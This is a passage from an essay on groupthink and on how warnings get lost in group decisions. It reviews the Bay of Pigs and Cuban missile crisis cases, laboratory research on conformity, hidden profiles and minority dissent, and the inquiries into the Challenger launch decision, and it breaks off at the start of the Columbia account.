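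Kennedy sent the plan back for changes several times, so these doubts had some effect. But he wanted above all to hide the American role, and the planners moved the landing to a remote swamp from the town of Trinidad, where the Joint Chiefs thought it more likely to succeed. From Trinidad, a defeated force could have escaped into the mountains to fight as guerrillas. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether this was still possible, and Bissell said that the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet an official inquiry found that Kennedy and his senior officials had approved the invasion partly because they believed the exiles could turn guerrilla. If both accounts are right, Kennedy still believed this after Bissell had told him otherwise.

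In one serious case, the lost warning came from supporters of the invasion. On the evening before the landing, Kennedy took Rusk's advice and postponed an air strike meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director protested, but when Rusk offered to let them speak to Kennedy, they decided there was no point. This may look like self-censorship, but deference to a superior explains it at least as well as a wish for harmony.

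### Other explanations for the invasion

The advisers may simply have had bad information. After a six-month investigation, the CIA's own inspector general concluded that the agency had no intelligence evidence that significant numbers of Cubans would join the invaders. The report (reposted by the National Security Archive, 2026) also found that CIA officials misled the White House about the chances of success and should have told Kennedy to halt the operation. Bissell's office disputed these conclusions. If the inspector general was right, the advisers were all relying on the same bad information and could have gone wrong even if everyone had spoken freely.

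Gleijeses (1995), who used newly declassified documents and interviews with participants, blames a misunderstanding. The CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed that it understood the other.

A political explanation also fits the record. According to the State Department's summary, Kennedy was eager to see Castro fall and did not want the embarrassment of disbanding the exile army, or the accusation that he had thrown away the last good chance to overthrow Castro. Schlesinger's April memo gave these consequences of cancelling a good deal of weight. In *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion*, Chester Bowles, one of the three outsiders whose objections Rusk kept from the group, urged Rusk not to go on "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". On this reading, Kennedy heard the main warning and took the risk anyway, so the warning failed at the last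 of the five stages, whereas Janis's symptoms mostly concern the first two.

These explanations can all be partly true. Schlesinger's testimony is good evidence that he held back in meetings, but much weaker evidence that speaking up would have changed the decision, since Kennedy already had Schlesinger's objections in writing.

### The missile crisis as a comparison

Janis's main contrast was with October 1962, when Kennedy and mostly the same advisers had to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy changed how the group worked, and Janis credited these changes with the better decision, a naval blockade. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI* describes meetings on 19 October from 11 a.m. to 7 p.m. By then most participants thought a blockade promising, but they kept discussing a military strike, and General Maxwell Taylor pointed out that choosing the blockade meant giving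 up an air strike.

The comparison is useful because the group's membership hardly changed, so the members' personalities cannot explain the difference, and their closeness probably cannot either. McCauley (1989), whose analysis Esser reviews, split the crisis into two decisions. The group quickly settled on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then carefully considered what form that response should take.

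McCauley also checked eight conditions for groupthink in Janis's cases. Five were present before the Bay of Pigs, and five before the careful choice of a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis. Cohesion and an outside threat were present in every case, so they could not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six conditions, which were present in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions and in 5 of 12 in the two good decisions. Without Watergate, the first figure falls to 15 of 30. The difference between the two groups is small and based on very few cases.

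### What the experiments found about leaders and friends

Flowers (1977) ran the first laboratory test. Teams of undergraduates played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep discipline. Some teams were made up of students who knew one another, and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders either to invite discussion or to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Each member also received some facts that the others lacked, so an observer could tell which facts went unmentioned.

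Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams with directive leaders. Whether the members knew one another made no difference. Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions. The directive leaders also pressed for both their own answer and unanimity, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

Leana (1985) tested a similar combination by asking student teams to recommend the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Teams whose leaders announced a preference early tended to adopt it after discussing fewer alternatives, but their members privately agreed less with the result, so some were apparently going along with a decision they doubted. Fodor and Smith (1982) found that groups shared less information when their leader had a strong need for power. In Richardson's 1994 experiment, groups with directive leaders reported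 more self-censorship and more shielding of the group from outside information, and they mentioned fewer facts. Esser counts four experiments that support Janis on leadership and one with mixed results.

Aldag and Fuller object that this finding is nearly true by definition, since a leader who shuts down discussion will leave a group with fewer options. Their criticism is fair for the counts of solutions but weaker for the results on private facts, because a leader can argue for an answer and still ask what everyone knows.

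Tests gave little support to the theory's predictions about cohesion. Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion based on personal liking may do some harm in large groups. Three studies of self-censorship, the symptom that matters most for warnings, found that members of more cohesive groups censored themselves less, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This may be because people find it easier to disagree with friends than with strangers.

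Janis had partly anticipated this result. He accepted that people who feel secure in a group have less fear of punishment for disagreeing, but thought they would come to believe in the group's plan without noticing. Turner and colleagues (1992) offered another defence of his theory. They argued that most experimenters had failed to make students see themselves as a group, because telling strangers that they have compatible personalities is not enough. In their own experiments, they had members discuss their similarities and wear group labels. The groups made poor decisions when cohesion and threat were both high, as Janis would predict, but they also did so when both were low, which his theory does not explain.

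### Scoring the historical cases

Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tried to make the case studies more rigorous. They took ten government decisions, including Janis's original seven, and had raters describe each group with a Q-sort, which involves sorting a fixed set of statements by how well each one fits. The raters sorted the statements to reflect the views expressed in historical books and articles about each decision. The researchers then compared the resulting profiles with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision making.

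The profiles matched Janis's classification of five decisions as groupthink and two as careful. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also fitted groupthink. Two other suspected cases did not: President Ford's rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Iran result shows that the raters did not simply label every failure groupthink.

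The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate the links in the chain. Faults in the group's structure and procedures strongly predicted concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking strongly predicted the symptoms, and the symptoms strongly predicted defective decision making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were weak predictors. Ten cases is a small sample for such a model, and the historians whose accounts the raters used already knew how each case had turned out.

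This is also Aldag and Fuller's main complaint about the case studies, most of which start from a fiasco and search it for symptoms. If four in five policy groups censor themselves, whether their decisions succeed or fail, a researcher who studies five fiascos will find self-censorship in about four of them. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn a group failed tend to infer that it worked badly. They also note that no experiment had tested the whole model, and none had produced results entirely consistent with it.

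Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) partly answered the complaint about case selection by scoring decisions in 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. The more procedural defects they found in a decision, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. This supports the theory's final claim, that defective procedure leads to bad outcomes, but leaves open whether a wish to agree caused the defects.

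Another reply treats groupthink as a syndrome, which a group can have without showing every symptom. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) took this view in a study of the Challenger launch, a disaster that researchers often cite as groupthink. But confidence in a decision and pressure to agree are also common in groups that decide well. Janis rejected this looser definition too, and in 1989 he still wanted to see nearly all the symptoms before diagnosing groupthink. Aldag recalled in The Psychologist, more than twenty years after the critique, that he and Fuller had found at least four views of what the word meant.

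Rose (2011) reports in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that Baron offered a more radical revision in 2005, arguing that groupthink is far more widespread than Janis thought. If so, close-knit and loose groups would both show the symptoms, which would explain why experiments find so little difference between them. But if successful groups show the symptoms too, finding them after a disaster is little evidence of what caused it. Baron's version makes the loss of warnings look more common and groupthink a weaker explanation for any particular fiasco.

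### From bad decisions to rare disasters

Most of Janis's cases are poor examples of tail risk. The Joint Chiefs gave the original plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion only a "fair chance" of success, even if local support appeared within two days, so failure was never a remote possibility. Pearl Harbor is a better example, because Kimmel's staff thought a full-scale surprise attack was almost out of the question. But nobody can say what probability the evidence supported on 6 December 1941, so the size of the officers' error is unknown. Janis also had no count of the advisers who predicted catastrophe and were wrong.

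The experimenters gave groups everyday problems, such as laying off staff or recruiting students. Leana counted how often groups discussed risks, and Esser lists no effect of leadership or cohesion on that count. Groups with directive leaders did bring up fewer of the facts their members knew. This result carries over best to minority warnings, because it matters most when only one person knows the fact. Suppose a member who knows of a danger mentions it 80 per cent of the time under an open leader and 40 per cent of the time under a directive one. Under the directive leader, the group will hear about the danger 95 per cent of the time if six members know of it and each decides independently whether to speak, but only 40 per cent of the time if one member knows.

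This is evidence against domineering leaders, and only indirectly against consensus. Kennedy could overrule everyone in the room, and the students were responding to a leader as well as to one another. The most direct comparison of decision rules in Esser's review is by Kameda and Sugimori (1993), who were studying how groups become trapped in a failing policy, not testing groupthink. Groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. A group that has ignored a warning may become trapped in a failing policy in the same way.

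A different voting method could recover a lost warning only if some of the silent members privately had doubts. McCauley concluded that some of the agreement over the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam was only public, but that the members in Janis's other groupthink cases had come to believe what they said. A secret ballot might have revealed Schlesinger's doubts, but it would not have produced a warning from Kimmel's staff if they sincerely believed that Japan would not dare to attack.

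## Laboratory experiments on dissent and unshared information

In experiments with students, psychologists choose who attends a meeting, what each person knows and which answer is right. They can therefore test how adding a doubter changes a group's decision, which is impossible for a historical case such as the Bay of Pigs meetings. Their experiments mostly concern the early stages at which a warning can be lost, when a member keeps quiet, speaks without effect or is outvoted.

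### Silence in front of a unanimous group

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which students had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat among several others who seemed to be volunteers but were secretly working for the experimenter. On certain trials, these confederates all named the same wrong line before the student's turn. The 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of those trials. The lines were easy to tell apart, since 35 of the 37 people who judged them alone made no mistakes, according to All About Psychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd*. About three-quarters of the students who faced a majority went along with it at least once.

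The effect depended heavily on unanimity. When one confederate gave the right answers, students made only about a quarter as many errors. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes two versions in which Asch then took this ally away. In one, the ally went over to the majority partway through. In the other, the ally mentioned an appointment with the dean and left the room, and students then made fewer errors than when the ally switched sides. Two engineers who don't know they share a worry are each in the position of the lone student until one of them speaks and the other gains an ally.

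Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 students, using five confederates in each group. The error rate among unpaid students was 33 per cent, close to the original and somewhat above the average of 25 per cent that Bond and Smith found across 44 close replications. Franzen and Mader paid about half of the students, chosen at random, one Swiss franc per correct answer, and this group's error rate was 25 per cent. Part of the difference may come from paid students looking more carefully, but some of the unpaid students had probably seen the right answer and kept it to themselves.

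Higher stakes may reduce dissent when the right answer is hard to see. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people did eyewitness tasks alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. The chance of a $20 prize cut the error rate by about half, to 15 per cent, on the easy version, but made people conform more on the difficult one. This makes sense if people who are unsure and want to be right treat the others' answers as evidence. The chance that a dam will fail is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so a worried engineer with a lot at stake may be more inclined to defer. The experiment was small, though, and other studies of incentives contradict one another.

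The students in Bern also answered five political questions after hearing the confederates answer. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap is between two groups under opposite pressures, and no students answered the questions without pressure. It is therefore a different measure from the result for lines, although Franzen and Mader treat the two as closely matching. If the pressure was equally strong in both directions, it moved about 19 per cent of students in each group away from the answer they would have given alone.

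Anonymity did not prevent conformity in an experiment that Crutchfield published in 1955. Among 40 people judging alone, 19 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Among 50 people answering anonymously under group pressure, 58 per cent agreed. A secret ballot may not prevent conformity if members already know what the others think.

When people stay silent in this way, a lone warning should be taken more seriously. In the earlier panel of twelve, one warning and eleven silences lowered the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 123,000, provided that everyone who saw a sign of danger spoke up. If a third of those who see a sign keep it to themselves, roughly the proportion of wrong answers in the line experiments, the same pattern lowers the chance only to about 1 in 2,100. The chair should still be fairly reassured, but the chance of disaster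 is nearly sixty times the earlier figure.

Students in Asch's experiments could only say which line matched. They could not ask the others what they had seen or measure the lines, whereas a committee member can usually explain a warning and ask for a test. The confederates also had instructions to stick to their answers, while real colleagues can change their minds when they hear a good reason. Experimenters had to let people talk to learn how groups respond to reasons.

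### Facts that only one member holds

Suppose three people are deciding whether to postpone a launch. There are seven reasons to postpone and four to go ahead, all equally important. Everyone knows all four reasons to go ahead, but only one of the reasons to postpone.

| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to postpone | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 6, 7 | 1 to 7 |
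| Reasons to go ahead | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8 to 11 |
| Balance | 4 to 3 for going ahead | 4 to 3 for going ahead | 4 to 3 for going ahead | 7 to 4 for postponing |

Each member arrives in favour of launching, having correctly judged the facts available to them. The group will launch unanimously if it votes at once, but will postpone if members first share everything they know. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best choice only by combining facts that each of them holds alone. The table adapts an example from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which introduced the task.

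Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones, while the descriptions of one or both rivals left out most or all of their bad points. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that other members might have different information.

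Of the 18 groups in which everyone had all the facts, 83 per cent chose A. Only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information did, although their members together always had the complete description. Discussion did little to correct the false impression. In 43 of the 47 groups that had a single favourite at the start, the group chose that candidate. In the 25 groups that began with three members against one, the lone member's candidate never won. Some of those lone members backed a worse candidate and should have lost. But all seven groups that chose A despite divided information had at least two members who preferred A from the start, which resembles the effect of an ally in the line experiments.

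These groups also did no better than a poll would have. Before the discussion, 23 per cent of the members with divided information preferred A. The evidence supported A, but the discussion failed to bring that out, and separate votes would have failed too. The result is a serious criticism of relying on discussion to combine what people know, but much weaker evidence that agreement-seeking groups give minority views less weight than voters do.

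Groups mention shared facts more often partly because more people can bring them up. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, filmed groups of three choosing an airline pilot and counted the facts they mentioned. Members brought up 79 per cent of the facts that everyone had and 55 per cent of those that only one person had. Once a fact had come up, they also repeated it more often if it was shared. A danger that only one member knows about may therefore get little discussion even after that member mentions it.

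Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite a calculation by Faulmüller and colleagues that almost half of groups would choose wrongly even if their members shared all their information. People favour facts that support their initial preference. In one experiment, participants who exchanged information with a fictitious partner also rated the partner as more competent when the partner's facts supported their own choice. Someone who brings unwelcome news about a project may lose credibility for that reason alone.

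Hearing other people's preferences also makes group members less likely to find the best option. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave people made-up reports of what their fellow group members preferred. Only 28 per cent found the best option, compared with 61 per cent of people who heard no preferences. Among face-to-face groups, 40 per cent found it when members discussed the facts before stating preferences, and 7 per cent when they stated preferences first. Nicholson and colleagues report both results. A chair who opens a safety meeting by asking each member whether the project should go ahead uses the less successful order.

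Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full facts. Nicholson and colleagues report from the same analysis that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how many of the unshared facts a group brought up, and 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on such facts. Bringing up every unshared fact seems to matter more than spending most of the discussion on them. However, these are correlations, and a capable group may both share more and decide better.

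### When one member disagrees from the start

In a hidden profile, the evidence of danger is scattered among the members in pieces that look harmless separately, so nobody may know that there is anything to warn about. The pilot experiment comes closer to the case of a member who has already concluded that the project is dangerous.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave each participant partial descriptions of four candidates, asked for a private preference, and formed groups according to those preferences. Members had to decide unanimously without their notes, and they knew that the combined facts clearly favoured one candidate.

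| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The third row is evidence against the claim that consensus buries minority views. In each of those 42 groups, only one member supported the right candidate before the discussion, so a majority vote then would have gone against that member or produced a three-way tie. After a discussion in which everyone had to agree, 62 per cent of the groups chose the right candidate. The other 38 per cent chose wrongly, so the member who had supported the right candidate must have given in.

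Disagreement appears to help even when the dissenter is mistaken. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that began in agreement. One of the groups that began in agreement found that its members' preferences matched and chose the candidate without discussing any facts. A false warning about one part of a machine might likewise lead a committee to find a real fault in another part. The difference between the first two rows of the table is only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

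A selection effect may also have inflated the success of the correct dissenters, because the experimenters could not randomly assign people to prefer the best candidate. Only about one person in nine picked that candidate from partial information in a pretest, and those who did may have been better at judging or arguing. This matters less for the second row, where nobody had the right answer.

Correct minorities did much better than the lone members in the student election, and this difference is harder to explain. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that a right answer existed and offered a chance to win a music voucher for finding it, whereas the student groups only had to decide who was best suited to the job. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, reports that a review of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups, found that groups performed better on problems with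 a correct answer than on questions that called for a consensus opinion. Whether a bridge will collapse has a correct answer, but if the chair asks the committee "are we all comfortable with this?", the members may treat it as a matter of opinion.

In the two studies reported in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) encouraged some groups to maintain consensus and others to think critically, then gave them a task based on the student election. The critical-thinking norm improved decisions, but the consensus norm did not. Groups with the consensus norm also placed more value on facts that everyone already had. These studies bear more directly on consensus than other hidden-profile experiments because the researchers changed what members thought a good discussion was for.

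Groups that discuss more carefully seem to get better results. Klocke (2007), in *Decision Making in Small Groups*, cites a study by Tasa and Whyte in which outside observers rated how vigilantly groups of business students solved problems, including how they considered benefits and risks. The groups rated more vigilant did better on a business simulation. Klocke adds that a fact can affect the decision only if members notice and understand it. Appointing someone to disagree can also help, though Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that it increased personal conflict.

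### Minorities that persist

A dissenter who loses the vote may still have changed some minds. Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) tested this by reversing the line experiment so that the confederates were in the minority. They showed blue slides to groups of six that included two confederates. When the confederates called every slide green, the four real participants said "green" about 8 per cent of the time, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the confederates called only two-thirds of the slides green, the real participants said "green" about 1 per cent of the time. People in groups without confederates almost never did.

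The participants then sorted a series of colours between blue and green on their own. Those who had sat with the consistent confederates called more of the borderline colours green than people who had not. The shift appeared even among participants who had never said "green" in front of the group.

Wood and colleagues (1994) found a similar pattern when they combined 97 studies of minority influence. Minorities had the largest effect on people's private answers to questions related to the minority's argument but not identical to it, and a smaller effect on what people said publicly. If the same is true of warnings, an engineer who argues that a valve is unsafe may lose the vote but still make some colleagues more worried about valves, even though the minutes will show that they agreed with the majority.

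Groups can reject members who keep disagreeing. In an experiment Schachter published in 1951, one confederate disagreed with a discussion group throughout, and another disagreed at first but then adopted the group's view. Members directed more and more of their remarks at the one who kept disagreeing, and in more cohesive groups they eventually rejected that person. Esser's review of groupthink experiments found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, so close colleagues may voice an objection more readily but find it harder to persist.

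Persuasiveness is also a poor sign that a dissenter is right. The confederates in the colour experiment were wrong whenever they called a slide green, and they had more influence when they did so for every slide. A member who keeps raising one danger because nobody has answered the evidence deserves more weight than one who warns at every meeting, but a tired committee may struggle to tell them apart.

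### When discussion strengthens caution

Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, an effect called group polarization. A group can even end up with a more extreme position than any member held at the start, according to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*. Deliberation therefore may not always play down danger, since discussion may make a group more worried if most of its members were worried to begin with.

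The student election shows the same tendency, with more members backing the favourite after discussion. Among members who had all the facts, support for A, the better candidate, rose from 67 per cent before the discussion to 85 per cent afterwards. In the groups whose information misleadingly favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent.

Members can also become more extreme for good reasons. Stasser and Titus draw on an explanation by Burnstein and Vinokur, who argued that people discover new arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose three members each know of five signs of danger and four of safety, so they arrive slightly worried. They all know the same four signs of safety and four of the danger signs, but each knows of one danger sign that the others don't. Once they have shared everything, they all know of seven signs of danger and still only four of safety,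 so they ought to be more worried than before.

Group polarization is less helpful to a lone warner, because the rest of the group leans the other way. Eleven members who are mildly confident in a project can give one another new reasons for confidence, while the twelfth, who doubts it, hears no new reasons for doubt. Early disagreement may weaken polarization. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Smith, Tindale and Dugoni in which groups that disagreed at the start polarized less than groups that agreed.

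### Rare disasters in the laboratory

A group that chose the wrong pilot in these experiments lost, at most, the chance of a music voucher. The groups choosing pilots talked for at most 55 minutes, whereas engineers may argue about a suspect part for months, with their jobs and other people's lives at stake. Participants in the line experiments and the hidden-profile tasks also never had to consider a small chance of an enormous loss. It is unclear whether a group that overlooks a candidate's good points would be equally prone to overlook a 1 per cent chance of an explosion.

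Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Williams and Taormina in which groups whose members disagreed beforehand were less prone to underestimate risks than groups whose members agreed. This suggests that a dissenter makes a group more careful about danger, but the study compared only groups, so it doesn't show whether people deciding alone would have done better than either kind.

Sniezek and Henry (1989) compared groups with individuals on uncertain estimates in general, not on rare catastrophes specifically. Collins explains in *Group decision making* that deliberating groups gave more accurate estimates but set narrower ranges around them, so they were about as overconfident as individuals. Ninety-eight per cent of participants thought their group's judgements were in the more accurate half. In a forecast of next month's sales, a better central estimate may make up for a range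 that is too narrow, but with a tail risk, the disaster lies at the far end of the range. Suppose a group improves its best estimate of a flood's height from 4 metres to 3.5, when the truth is 3.2, but also lowers the highest level it considers possible from 8 metres to 5. The group has become more accurate about ordinary floods but has stopped planning for one that would overtop a 6-metre wall.

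An experimenter could test the question directly by giving people a known 1 per cent chance of losing 100 euros, an expected loss of 1 euro, and asking what they would pay to remove the risk. One member of each group could then privately receive reliable evidence that the chance is really 10 per cent, which raises the expected loss to 10 euros. After discussion, some groups would have to agree on a price, while in others each member would write down their own. If the agreed prices were well below both 10 euros and the average written price, the requirement to agree would be reducing the warning's influence.

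## Disaster inquiries: Challenger, Columbia and Fukushima

Accident inquiries, unlike laboratory experiments, show what experts did with a warning when lives depended on it. Investigators can often compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over memos. Inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) and the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant (2011) found that such warnings had come before each disaster.

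### The telephone call before Challenger

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets, and one joint let hot gas through. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA about the cold weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from people on both sides of the argument.

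Thiokol had something close to a veto, because NASA required each contractor to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly. Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the boosters and reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and through him to Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight.

At about 8:45 p.m. on 27 January, people at Thiokol in Utah, Marshall and the launch site in Florida joined a conference call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the O-ring seals, explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to close the gap in the joint. On a flight in January 1985, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past one of them than on any other flight. The forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

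Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. Somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked far more, but he had no figures when asked to quantify the danger. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Yet Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, at first backed the engineers and then asked for five minutes off the line.

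The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers and stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his "engineering hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then settled on launching. Boisjoly testified that nobody polled the engineers.

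At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read the new recommendation to everyone on the call. The managers still considered the cold a concern but called the data inconclusive. They argued that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that a second ring provided a backup. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later explained that he had already made his case and that managers had the right to decide.

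Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call and was told that the matter was not his concern. At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that the two organisations had resolved the issue. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, but remembered Reinartz describing "a unanimous position". Nobody told Aldrich or Moore about the dispute. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit.

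Four Thiokol managers used their authority to overrule their engineers. NASA's procedure required Thiokol and Marshall to agree, and those four managers gave Thiokol's agreement. Lucas heard about the agreement but very little about how Thiokol had reached it.

The burden of proof also shifted during the evening. Formally, the shuttle could not launch unless Thiokol certified that the boosters were ready, but this veto was of little use if Thiokol's staff believed they needed proof of failure to use it. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night its staff felt they had to prove the boosters would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

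The witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. McDonald testified that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, according to the Commission's hearing record, while Mulloy said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission sided with the engineers and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. The witnesses were all explaining their part in seven deaths, so their accounts of motive deserve less trust than the times, charts and faxes.

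### The comparison nobody made

The engineers had better evidence than they used. The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all 4 at 63°F (17°C) or below.

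If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. Boisjoly could have worked this out by hand in a few minutes, but the calculation covered only damage to the rings, and all 24 flights had returned. The record supported a prediction that the rings would be damaged again at 36°F, the temperature at lift-off, but it did not show how often such damage would destroy the shuttle.

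Whether a small chance of disaster justified waiting depended on how much waiting would cost. Suppose that losing the shuttle would cost $3 billion and a one-day delay would cost $1 million. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 3,000. If a permanent 53°F rule would ground the fleet for months at a cost of $300 million, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 10 to justify the rule. Mulloy was arguing partly about the permanent rule, while Boisjoly was arguing about whether to launch the next morning. The managers could have postponed the launch and argued about the rule later.

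### Groupthink or routine?

The groupthink researchers saw a clear case of groupthink in the Commission's report. Esser reports that he and Lindoerfer found 88 statements in it for or against some element of the theory. Twice as many supported groupthink as contradicted it, and the ratio rose during the last day before the launch. Moorhead and two colleagues, working mainly from the same report, found all eight of Janis's symptoms, while Esser found five in a later study. This difference suggests that the diagnosis depends a good deal on the reader.

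In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how she went back to the records behind the report expecting to find misconduct and instead found people who followed the rules. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it before each later flight. Members of the Commission thought the waivers meant he had ignored the constraint. Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review.

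In Vaughan's account, the danger grew through a series of agreements. Engineers found unexpected damage on a returned booster and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. When the next shuttle came back safely, that judgement became the precedent for the next decision. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The Commission's questioning showed how thin the margin had been at one stage. Managers expected an O-ring to lose at most 90 thousandths of an inch and had evidence that it would still seal after losing 95. Later tests raised that limit to 125.

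By January 1986, managers and engineers had jointly decided many times that some O-ring damage was acceptable, so a warning based on O-ring damage sounded familiar. These joint decisions matter more for the study of consensus than the shouting on the night before the launch. The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had recommended the earlier flights, and some of the charts that Thiokol sent that night came from presentations that had ended in a recommendation to fly.

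Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, also disputes that the engineering staff was united. Some Thiokol engineers favoured launching, but the Commission called only opponents to testify. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, which could still be true if those in favour kept quiet. NASA's engineering culture required numbers to support every recommendation, which was sensible when engineers recommended launching but dangerous when they recommended waiting.

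Vaughan's account explains more than groupthink does. It covers the years before the launch as well as the last evening, and it does not depend on the people on the call being a close-knit group. They hardly were, since they worked for two organisations in three places and argued for more than two hours. But her finding that managers followed the rules excuses the managers more than the system. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. Vaughan found that day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

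The silence after Reinartz's question fits both readings. People in Florida and Alabama did not know that engineers in Utah still objected. The engineers did not know that, during the break, their colleagues at the other sites expected a cancellation and that Marshall's top decision maker was listing the people to telephone. In Asch's experiments, one ally was enough for most people to give the right answer, but here people on each side did not know they had allies. If Reinartz had asked each person by name, Boisjoly would have had to say yes or no, and Lucas could have been told the decision was unanimous only if Boisjoly had given way.

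### Columbia: three requests for a picture

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The foam was up to 27 inches (69 cm) long and struck at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. Military cameras might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit.

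The accident board counted three separate requests for such pictures and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, in a passage that Spaceflight Now reproduced.

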